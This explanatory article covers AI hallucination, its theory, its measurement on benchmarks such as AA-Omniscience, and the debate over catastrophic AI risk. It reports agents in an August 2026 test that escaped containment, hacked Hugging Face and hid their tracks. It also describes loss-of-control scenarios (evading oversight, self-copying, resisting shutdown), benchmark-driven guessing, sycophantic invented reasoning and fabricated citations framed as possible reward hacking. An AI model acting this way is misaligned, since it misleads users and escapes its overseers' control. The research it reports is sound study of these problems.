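# AI hallucination and the loss of entry-level jobs, compared with catastrophic AI risk

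## Which researchers name these harms, and what they are set against

Hallucination and the loss of entry-level jobs are two near-term harms that people attribute to artificial intelligence, meaning damage that AI systems already in use are doing or are about to do. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a language model presents as true, such as a citation of a court case that never took place. On jobs, people worry that employers will use AI for the routine work through which young people used to learn a profession, and will hire fewer of them. Some prominent researchers and economists say that governments and companies should act on harms like these now. Others prioritize the possibility that AI will kill or disempower humanity. Quite a few people hold both concerns.

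### How developers make a language model

A language model is the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To write an answer, it picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which developers tune in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model goes through a huge body of text (web pages, books, computer code) and predicts each token from the ones before it. The penalty for each prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 if p was one half and about 4.6 if p was one in a hundred. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the penalty. After trillions of tokens, the model has learned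 grammar, many facts and some ability to reason, since all of these help with prediction.

A pretrained model only continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Post-training, the second stage, turns it into an assistant. Developers first train the model on sample conversations that show the behavior they want. Then they have it produce many answers, have a grader score them, and adjust the parameters to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The grader can be a person, a second model that imitates people's judgments, or a program that checks whether code runs or a sum is correct. Developers use the same method to train agents, models that operate software tools and work through long tasks with little supervision.

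### What existential risk means

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI causes death or disruption on a very large scale. Existential risk is the part of it that involves human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A cyberattack that closed a country's hospitals for a month would be catastrophic but not existential, because people would rebuild afterwards.

Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, explains that experts usually have two routes to catastrophe in mind. One is misuse, in which people do the harm and AI supplies what they lacked, such as the expertise to make a biological or chemical weapon. The other is loss of control, in which an AI system evades oversight, copies itself and resists shutdown while pursuing goals its developers never intended. Researchers call such a system misaligned, and they use the term "alignment" for the work of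 preventing this. Many of them particularly fear that loss of control could come through recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds a better AI, which then builds a better one, faster than people can understand or check the results. Scribner also notes that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged the systems of its day incapable of causing a loss of control. They would first have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding what they do and getting into real-world systems.

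People in the field often estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, which they call p(doom). Some use "doom" to mean human extinction, others the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control over society, so two people who both say 10% may be talking about different events. The estimates that Scribner collects include 99.99% from Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, and around 20% from Elon Musk. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10–25%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's models, told CNN in August 2026 that his figure was 10–20%, and added that anyone who gives such a figure "is really just making a wild guess". Yann LeCun, another pioneer and the founder of AMI Labs, agrees that these figures are guesses and considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".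 Estimates that differ this widely reflect what each person fears and can't be treated as measurements of the danger.

Scribner's guide also includes a chart from a survey of experts by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. The experts estimated how likely various kinds of AI risk were to cause catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 if the industry stayed on its current path. Dangerous AI capabilities ranked highest at 21.5%, followed by cyberattacks and weapons at 21%. False information ranked last in the chart, but the experts still put it at 12.8%. A problem that most people would consider a near-term harm can therefore also count as a catastrophic risk, depending on how far one thinks it could go.

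### The warnings of September 2026

A summer incident gave the September warnings much of their force. In August, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment and reached the open internet. According to ABC7 Los Angeles' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026), a swarm of about 700 agents then hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, and tried to cover their tracks, to complete the test. The testers had deliberately removed safeguards to find the limits of what the models could do, so the episode does not show how a released product behaves, but it does show a large group of agents doing something nobody had asked for.

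On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who worked on pretraining, resigned from Anthropic and posted a thread on X. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) quotes its opening, in which Coxon accuses Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses people at almost everything. Coxon then wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives tone this down for the press.

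That second claim is about what people at the companies think, which Coxon was qualified to describe. Even Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who rejects the forecast itself, grants in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that Coxon could testify to the thinking at the two companies after about three years there, mostly at OpenAI.

Coxon's colleagues backed him within hours. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising AI systems, wrote that concern generally rises with seniority. VandeHei and Allen (2026) relayed these posts in *Anthropic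 insiders warn AI could kill all humans* and remarked that warnings so vague are "impossible to validate or appraise".

The coverage gave too little weight to the details of these warnings. Coxon spoke of the end of the decade, about four years away, while Hubinger spoke of a decade ending in 2036. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* that Hubinger also called current risks low. His fear is therefore about systems that nobody has built yet. Staff also agreed less than it appeared. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, whom Zeteo counts among those raising the alarm, wrote that he did not know what probability he gave to literal extinction, only that AI could go badly for humanity in a number of ways. The posts are good evidence that many insiders are frightened, but they do not settle whether that fear is justified.

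Amodei joined in on Saturday, September 12 (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies must increase their models' capabilities more slowly. First, he says AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it now helps to build the next generation of AI. Second, he thinks the Hugging Face swarm did little damage only because it was not capable enough. He worries that within 6–12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

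His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need help from governments, for legal reasons.
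3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that the other side complies.

Amodei is not proposing a halt, and here he differs from Coxon. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the pseudonymous blogger paddo (2026), compares the two texts. Coxon's thread raises the possibility of a temporary ban on improving model capabilities, while Amodei says that pacing does not mean stopping training or technical progress. Amodei nevertheless told CNN the next day that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". In a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that he considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes that careful developers can make AI safe. He also objects to p(doom), rejecting the idea that AI carries a fixed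 chance of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. On that view, a figure such as 10% is partly a forecast of how people will behave, and it may itself change their behavior.

### Who names which harm

Other researchers thought these warnings were overdone. Two days after Coxon's thread, Marcus told his readers that they need not worry about extinction by 2030. His main objection is that even if a superintelligent machine wanted to take over, one would still have to explain how that leads to the death of every last human, and he has never seen anyone do so convincingly. Sauvik Das, who works on AI and cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon University, told ABC News much the same, and doubted that any model could improve itself beyond human control while chips and high-quality data remain scarce. But he sees a "real risk" that AI makes it far easier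 for malicious people to do harm on an unprecedented scale.

Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, goes further. According to the summary of Democracy Now!'s interview *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she complains that company leaders market their products as superintelligent "instead of discussing faulty, unreliable systems". An earlier Democracy Now! interview, *Deep Unlearning* (2026), was about AI entrenching bias and inequality. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, is milder. He told Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, that people should obviously worry about an apocalypse, but that he had a thousand other worries about things already on their way. He wants a policy that encourages augmentation, where AI helps a worker with a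 task, over automation, where AI does the task instead.

The table lists statements by eight people. A dash means that the cited remark deals only with catastrophe, though the speaker may well have near-term worries too.

| Person | Near-term harm named | View of catastrophic risk | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethan Mollick | Effects on jobs; damage to schools | Worth worrying about, but it takes up too much attention | November 2, 2026 (Mills) |
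| Timnit Gebru | "Faulty, unreliable systems"; bias and inequality | Skeptical; finds the claims overblown | August 13 and October 1, 2026 (Democracy Now!) |
| Gary Marcus | Harms already under way; concentration of power in AI companies | Rejects extinction by 2030; sees many other real risks | September 10, 2026 (Marcus) |
| Sauvik Das | — | Doubts loss of control; finds misuse more plausible | September 16, 2026 (ABC7 Los Angeles) |
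| Yann LeCun | — | Much less likely than nuclear holocaust | Reported September 9, 2026 (Scribner) |
| Geoffrey Hinton | — | 10–20%, by his own account a guess | August 12, 2026 (Scribner) |
| Dario Amodei | "Serious economic disruption" | Fears misuse and loss of control; wants a slower pace | September 12, 2026 (Amodei) |
| Evan Hubinger | — (calls current risks low) | More than 10% for the death of all humans within a decade | September 8, 2026 (VandeHei and Allen) |

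No remark in the table comes closer to describing hallucination than Gebru's "faulty, unreliable systems", which could also cover many other problems. None of the remarks singles out junior workers. Mollick speaks of jobs in general and Amodei of the whole economy, although Amodei has also made a forecast for entry-level jobs, discussed below. Hallucination and the loss of entry-level jobs are therefore two of many varied present harms. They are worth isolating because researchers can measure them at least in part, unlike most of the others.

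The people in the table also don't divide neatly into two camps. Amodei names economic disruption in the same sentence as loss of control and bioterrorism, and he was raising both kinds of risk before September. In June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he asked for mandatory tests of advanced models for risks that included biological weapons and loss of control, while Anthropic proposed wage insurance and a wider social safety net for people whom AI puts out of work. His long January essay, Semafor reported, warned against both "doomerism" and dismissing the risks. He also runs a company that sells the technology, and critics suspect that such warnings serve its interests. Mollick, on the other side, accepts that the apocalypse is reasonable to worry about. Gebru and Hubinger are far apart, but the people between them would accept much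 the same list of dangers and often disagree about which should come first.

It remains to ask how damage that people can already see and count compares with a catastrophe that may never come, and whether concern for one takes attention, money or political will from the other. Mollick thinks that talk of existential risk draws attention and resources away from near-term harms, a claim known as the distraction argument. Answering one question does not settle the other, since someone could think extinction is by far the graver danger and still agree with Mollick that talk of it crowds out a policy for jobs.

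## What hallucination is and why language models do it

Comparing hallucination with a catastrophe requires knowing what the word covers and whether developers can eliminate the problem. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a small example of a plausible falsehood presented as true. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered July 3, June 15 and January 1, but Kalai was born in the autumn.

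The model could have answered "I don't know", which researchers call abstention. Instead, it gave a specific date without expressing any doubt. If it had written "I'm only guessing, but perhaps June 15", the date would still have been wrong, but the answer would not count as a hallucination, because the user would know to check it.

### What counts as a hallucination

Unlike a misspelling, a hallucination is an error that makes a false claim about the world. Hallucinations are harder to distinguish from deception, because a lie and a hallucination can look identical. Naboulsi (2026) argues in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* that a model deceives only if it represents a gap between what it believes and what it reports, and acts on that gap. A model that makes up a birthday may not contain the correct one, in which case it is not deceiving anyone by this definition.

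Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. It need not involve a false statement of fact (a chatbot can gush over a bad poem), but it often occurs with hallucination. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers gave Claude a hard math problem and a wrong hint about the answer. Claude sometimes sycophantically accepted the hint and worked backwards from it, hallucinating steps to support it. Hallucination also differs from human-made misinformation, in which a person originates the falsehood. If someone asks a chatbot for a fake news story and publishes it as news, the model has written fiction on request and that person is responsible for the falsehood. But a lawyer who unknowingly files a brief full of cases invented by a chatbot is passing on a hallucination.

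If a model repeats a false claim that it picked up from a website, that is a hallucination under the definition used here, since the claim is plausible, false and presented as true. Some researchers would call it a copying error, because they reserve "hallucination" for output with no basis in the training data or the user's prompt. Both kinds of error mislead the user, but cleaner data would help much more with copied errors than with invented ones.

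A model that guesses a birthday at random will be right about once in 365 tries. The correct guess isn't a hallucination, because it is true, but the model produced it in the same way as the 364 false ones. Counting false statements therefore undercounts guessing. Similarly, a longer answer can end correctly even when its reasoning contains a false fact. To build a set of test questions, *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) took practice attempts that had ended in the correct answer and searched their reasoning for false facts. For trivia questions, a second model picked out three suspicious claims per attempt and checked them on the web. A grader that looks only at the final answer would give full reward to an attempt with a false fact in its reasoning.

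Researchers call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the prompt, and extrinsic if it contradicts the training data or the outside world. Miscounting the letters in a word is intrinsic. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, and other chatbots gave answers as high as 7. No knowledge was missing, since the word was in the question, but the model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and got the count right. The definition of hallucination therefore covers falsehoods with quite different causes, and we shouldn't expect one explanation to fit them all.

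### Why true training data still produces falsehoods

Much later work starts from the explanation in Kalai's preprint, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) revised and extended in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. Their first claim is that pretraining would produce false statements even if every sentence in the training data were true.

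OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the preprint, compares learning spelling to telling cats from dogs in photos, and learning obscure facts to predicting the pets' birthdays. Given millions of labeled photos, a program can learn to tell cats from dogs. But no program, however advanced, could learn to predict birthdays from photos labeled with them, because nothing in a photo reveals a birthday.

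To make this exact, Kalai and colleagues compare writing with judging. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training data, and the other half are errors picked at random. For each item the model must decide whether it is valid. Nobody has to train a separate judge for this, because the language model already assigns a probability to every text. One can count a text as "accepted" if its probability exceeds a certain threshold. The theorem then links the model's mistakes as a judge to its mistakes as a writer:

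err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a text the model writes is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of items it misjudges in the test ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |V| is the number of valid texts and |E| the number of plausible errors. The threshold for acceptance is 1/|E|.
- δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to all the texts it accepts and the share of the training distribution that those same texts make up.

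The factor of 2 comes from the design of the test. Errors make up half of the test and are all equally likely, so each one accounts for 1/(2|E|) of the items. If the model accepts an error, it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, so it writes the error more than twice as often as the test contains it. Rejecting valid texts also leads to errors, but less directly. A calibrated model must give the texts below the threshold about as much total probability as they have in the training data. Only a little of that can go to valid texts, since there are at most |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|, so the rest must go to errors.

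For a model answering questions, |V|/|E| is the number of valid answers to each question divided by the number of false ones. A question about someone's birthday has 364 false answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio is 2/364, or about 0.005. If the model misjudges 30% of the test items and δ is 0.02, err is at least 0.6 − 0.005 − 0.02, or about 0.57, so more than half of its answers will be false. If it misjudged only 1% of the items, this lower bound would fall below zero and the theorem would allow a model with no errors, which is roughly the situation with spelling.

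The argument works only if δ is small, and pretraining tends to make it so. The penalty in pretraining is −ln p, as explained above. If a model gave its accepted texts too much or too little probability overall, scaling all their probabilities down or up would reduce the average penalty, so training removes the imbalance. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would predict text very badly and have a large δ. The theorem therefore shows only that a program must err if it predicts text well and some of the facts in that text follow no pattern.

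### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts this affects using an idea from Alan Turing. If 20% of the items in a large sample occur exactly once, the chance that the next item will be new is also about 20%. By the same reasoning, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should give false answers to at least about 20% of birthday questions.

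Facts seen once in training matter, even though the model could memorize them, because their number indicates how many facts the model hasn't seen at all. The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* treats the answer to a question that never came up in training as if it were drawn at random after training ended. Training can't depend on that answer, so the model's judgment on such questions is no better than a coin toss.

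The full bound subtracts some corrections from the 20%. One correction depends on the amount of training data, and with only a thousand examples it is so large that the bound gives no useful floor. With 100 million examples, the corrections for birthdays total about 2 percentage points, which leaves a floor of 18% minus δ. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model that comes close to this floor, so the floor is about as low as a calibrated model can go. By the same reasoning, models seldom get a country's capital or Einstein's birthday wrong because those facts appear many times in the data.

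It fits fake references less well. Published books and papers are mentioned often, on web pages, in résumés and in other papers, so few of them should appear only once. Yet made-up references have been one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the model itself may be at fault, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. They call this a "poor model" error and put letter-counting mistakes in the same class. An extreme case is the trigram model of the 1980s, which predicted each word from the two before it. After "was completely out of", it could not use the "she" or "he" at the start of the sentence, so it had to get "her mind" or "his mind" wrong at least half the time. The suggestion is reasonable, but it means that the theory's most precise prediction doesn't cover fake references.

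### Why post-training does not remove the fault

Post-training could in principle teach a pretrained model to abstain whenever it is unsure, and developers try to do this. Kalai and colleagues think they only partly succeed because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is right with probability p scores p points on average by answering and zero by abstaining, so guessing scores higher on average whenever the model has any chance of being right.

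Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues report that o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and almost never abstained. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead of GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini made more than three times as many errors. If each correct answer earned a point and each error lost one, GPT-5-mini would score about −5 per 100 questions and o4-mini about −56.

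Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that OpenAI reviewed gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, uses a model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale, but "I don't know" could still score lower than a decent answer containing some hallucinations. Specialized hallucination tests exist, but OpenAI argues that a few of them can't offset hundreds of tests that reward guessing.

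The classic remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers, as some school exams do. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points. A model that is right with probability p can expect p − (1−p)·t/(1−t) points from answering, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The preprint mistakenly gives 2, which the *Nature* version corrects.) With an 80% chance of being right, the model earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering. With a 70% chance, it averages 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it does better to abstain.

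### The open-rubric proposal

Kalai and colleagues add two proposals to this old idea. The first is to state the penalty for a mistake in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. The same model could then guess freely in a quiz but hold back on a question about an elevator's load limit, whereas a single hidden penalty would force every model toward one level of caution. The second is to add the penalty to the benchmarks that companies already compete on, because another specialized test would be easy to ignore.

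They tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple safeguard in which the model answers each question twice, checks whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table gives the average score per question, first without the safeguard and then with it.

| Model | Not told the scoring; errors cost 0 | Not told; errors cost 1 | Told; errors cost 0 | Told; errors cost 1 |
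|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column illustrates the problem. The safeguard reduced errors in all four models but also lowered their accuracy, so a company trying to rank well on the leaderboard would leave it out. With an open rubric, the safeguard raised every score.

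The second column shows that a penalty makes the safeguard worthwhile even when the model isn't told about the penalty. With an open rubric, models also change their behavior because they know the stakes. Grok 4 went from 0.02 to 0.22 with no safeguard, just from being told that it would lose a point for each error. The gains in the third column are less convincing. The instructions there told the model always to answer, so the researchers replaced the safeguard with one that picks the better of two answers, which makes the third column a poor comparison with the first.

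Models also adjust too little to stated penalties. When a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so a program that replied "I don't know" to everything would have beaten them. The experiment shows that open rubrics would give companies a reason to adopt safeguards. But the researchers didn't train any model on these rubrics, so they can't show how much less a model trained this way would hallucinate. They also note that real users rarely tell a chatbot how sure it needs to be.

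### Is hallucination inevitable?

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, say that hallucination is inevitable, and offer several proofs. One uses diagonalization, a technique from the mathematician Georg Cantor. It lists all possible models and all possible questions, then defines the "truth" so that the answer to question 1 differs from what model 1 outputs, the answer to question 2 differs from what model 2 outputs, and so on. Every model is then wrong at least once. Another proof uses the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will ever finish running. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer this for every program, so a model that always answers yes or no will be wrong infinitely often. A third relies on the fact that a model of limited size can't store an unlimited number of unrelated facts.

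The proofs are weaker than they sound because they don't allow the model to abstain. In the halting proof, the model may output only yes or no. In the diagonal proof, "I don't know" counts as a hallucination because it differs from the answer the proof defines as true. Kalai and colleagues give a simple counterexample: a program that never hallucinates because it answers only calculations and a fixed list of questions, and says "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI adds that a small model can sometimes recognize its limits more easily than a large one. For example, a model that has learned no Māori can decline every question in Māori.

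Mohsin and colleagues do show the weaker claim that no model can know everything. The preprint cites other theoretical work which found that a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or miss part of the range of valid output. So a model free of hallucinations is possible, but people might find it too cautious to be very useful.

Search tools reduce hallucination, as Kalai and colleagues accept, but don't eliminate it. A model that can look up Kalai's birthday has less need to guess. But when the search finds nothing useful, right-or-wrong marking still rewards a guess, and looking things up doesn't help a model count letters. Mohsin and colleagues point out that a model can take in only a limited amount of retrieved text, that the ranking of results is noisy, and that the answer may not follow the documents even when they are the right ones. Naboulsi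 cites a 2025 study in which commercial legal research tools hallucinated 17–33% of the time despite having a case-law database to search.

### Does the reward cause the guessing?

The argument about benchmarks shows that developers have an incentive to build models that guess, but not that this incentive caused any particular model to guess. OpenAI concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Naboulsi looked for more direct evidence in fake citations. The study compared how open-weight models at successive stages of training answered 900 questions from law, science and medicine. Some questions had well-known sources, some had real but obscure ones, and some had none, so any citation for those had to be fake.

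Post-training raised the fabrication rate from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations raised it further in the post-trained models but lowered it in the original pretrained ones. A request for citations had a clearly larger effect than a request for an equally long answer, so length doesn't explain the increase. Naboulsi also trained a simple grader based only on surface features of the citations, not on whether they existed. It scored the post-trained answers higher 86% of the time because they contained more citations.

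So a careless grader would reward this behavior. But Naboulsi preregistered a prediction that fabrication would rise most where the incentive to fabricate was greatest, and it didn't. The results also fit another explanation, that post-training teaches models to follow instructions, so a model asked for sources will supply some, whether or not they are real. Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven". Settling the question would require changing the reward during training and seeing whether fabrication changes with it. The models were also fairly small, with 8 to 72 billion parameters, so the rates are weak evidence about the leading systems of late 2026.

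### What happens inside the model

Other research examines activations, the numbers a model computes between reading a question and writing an answer. Activations can help explain hallucination because missing knowledge is not its only cause. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), reviewing earlier studies, concludes that models also fail to retrieve, compare or apply facts they have learned. Training a model on new facts can even increase hallucination about facts it already had.

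*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) identified patterns of activation, called features, that respond almost only to names familiar to the model, and others that respond almost only to unfamiliar ones. When the researchers turned up the feature for familiar names during a question about a made-up athlete, the model became more likely to invent facts about him. Anthropic then found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where declining to answer is the default. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates a "known entity" feature, which switches off the default and lets the model answer. For an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin, the default stays on and Claude declines. When the researchers artificially activated the "known entity" feature, Claude stated quite consistently that Batkin plays chess.

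This suggests how hallucinations arise without tampering. A name may be familiar enough to switch off the default even though the model knows nothing else about the person, and the model then has to produce something. As *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) notes, the mechanism that recognizes a name appears to be separate from the one that retrieves facts about the person, so a model can recognize a name but fail to retrieve those facts. Anthropic's method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and other parts of the model may also matter.

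In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten small open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before each model wrote its first word, they compared its score for the best token to start an answer with its score for the best token to start an abstention. The option with the higher score matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. On average, the models leaned toward answering 27% of the questions that had no answer. They also traced this preference to a small set of components, typically about 5% of the total. The components that push toward answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that push toward abstaining mostly act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision.

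Abstention is the default in Claude but a late correction in the small models, possibly because Anthropic had trained Claude specifically against hallucination. In both, the error is often in the decision to answer. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small program to read the components they had found and decide whether the model should answer. Its decisions were right 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own, and it needlessly blocked far fewer good answers. However, they tested only whether models abstain on unanswerable questions, and many hallucinations are wrong answers to answerable questions.

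Sometimes the fix is even simpler. In yes-or-no tests, *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found a case where the model's internal scores ranked valid statements above invalid ones quite well, but all the scores were far above the cutoff, so the model answered yes every time. Moving the cutoff raised its accuracy to 81%.

These results blur the line between hallucination and deception a little, because a model can carry a signal that a question has no answer and still answer with confidence. But the signal Nguyen and colleagues describe has little effect on the output, and nothing in their experiments suggests that the model uses it to mislead anyone.

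Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, question whether guessing is the right description of hallucination. In six models they looked for neurons, the network's smallest computing units, whose activity predicts a hallucination, and found that fewer than one in a thousand were enough. In Llama-3.3-70B, these neurons identified false answers to trivia questions with 83% accuracy, compared with 68% for the same number of random neurons. In a smaller Llama model, however, they did worse than random neurons on questions about made-up things. When the researchers amplified the neurons, the models generally became more willing to accept false premises, to abandon a correct answer when the user objected, and to follow harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues conclude that hallucination is part of a broader tendency to give people what they ask for at the expense of the truth. On this view,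 it is closely related to sycophancy, and better marking of factual tests would address only part of the problem.

The neurons also predicted hallucinations in the pretrained versions of the models. This is consistent with Kalai and colleagues' claim that the problem starts in pretraining, and suggests that post-training preserves it.

Experiments that alter activations are easy to misread. In one described in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, disabling 200 features had a strong effect, well beyond chance, and these features seemed to control whether the model abstained. A check of the answers showed that the model was only making more things up. Its wrong answers about known names rose from 62% to 77%, and its correct ones fell from 8% to zero. There may also be no single set of features that controls abstention. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*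 (2026) compared hallucinations on two tests and found that they came from different failures. On questions with misleading premises, the model did too little to check the premise. On plain factual questions, it retrieved information but failed to coordinate it into an answer.

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, compared three reasons for a model not to answer: the question is ambiguous, the model lacks the knowledge, or the request is harmful. In the small models they tested, all three share part of the same internal signal, and strengthening or weakening it for one reason also affected the others. A developer who makes a chatbot less likely to refuse harmless requests could therefore unintentionally make it less likely to say when it doesn't know.

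## How often models hallucinate and what damage it does

Without access to a model's internals, testers can measure how often it guesses when it should abstain. On AA-Omniscience, one of the best-known tests of this, the rates for leading models in autumn 2026 ranged from 4% to 59%. Some news reports wrongly treat these rates as the share of answers that were false.

### How AA-Omniscience works

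Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, introduced the test in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An AI agent wrote them from authoritative publications and dropped any that were ambiguous or too easy. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The model has no search tool and is told to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

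A second model then grades each answer. For the coke question, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If c is the number of correct answers, p partially correct, i incorrect and a abstentions, then:

- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate excludes the questions a model answers correctly. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 59%. It answers 59% of the other 50 wrongly, which is about 30, and either abstains on the remaining 20 or so or gets them partly right. If it abstains on all of those, about 37% of the roughly 80 answers it gives are false.

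The table shows results from v1.1, the current version of the test. They come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and from its leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones. The table gives a range for GPT-6.2 Astra because its accuracy was second only to Claude Fable 5.2's, and so lies between the figures for Opus 5.5 and Fable.

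| Model | Correct, per 100 | Hallucination rate | Wrong, per 100 | Abstained or partly right, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | about 57% | about 12 | about 9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | about 65–79 | 59% | about 12–21 | about 9–14 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65 | 50% | about 17 | about 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 11% | about 5 | about 37 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 4% | about 2 | about 50 |

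Even the "wrong" column is a poor guide to everyday use. Only an expert in the field would know the answers to the questions, and most people don't ask chatbots about topics as specialized as coal coke. On the other hand, models in the test are told that no answer is better than a wrong one, and few users tell them that.

### Why a model that knows more can have a worse rate

Claude Fable 5.2 answers far more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Argon, but its hallucination rate is about 14 times as high. This is partly because Fable gives more wrong answers, and partly because of the formula, which divides wrong answers by the total of wrong answers and abstentions. For example, a model that answers 50 questions correctly and 20 incorrectly, and abstains on 30, has a rate of 20/50, or 40%. If its developer then trains it to answer 25 of those 30 correctly, it abstains on only 5, and its rate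 rises to 20/25, or 80%, even though it makes the same number of errors.

A model that knows little can still have a low hallucination rate if it declines to answer nearly everything it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis reported that MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on the September 2026 leaderboard for an earlier version of the test, at 1%.

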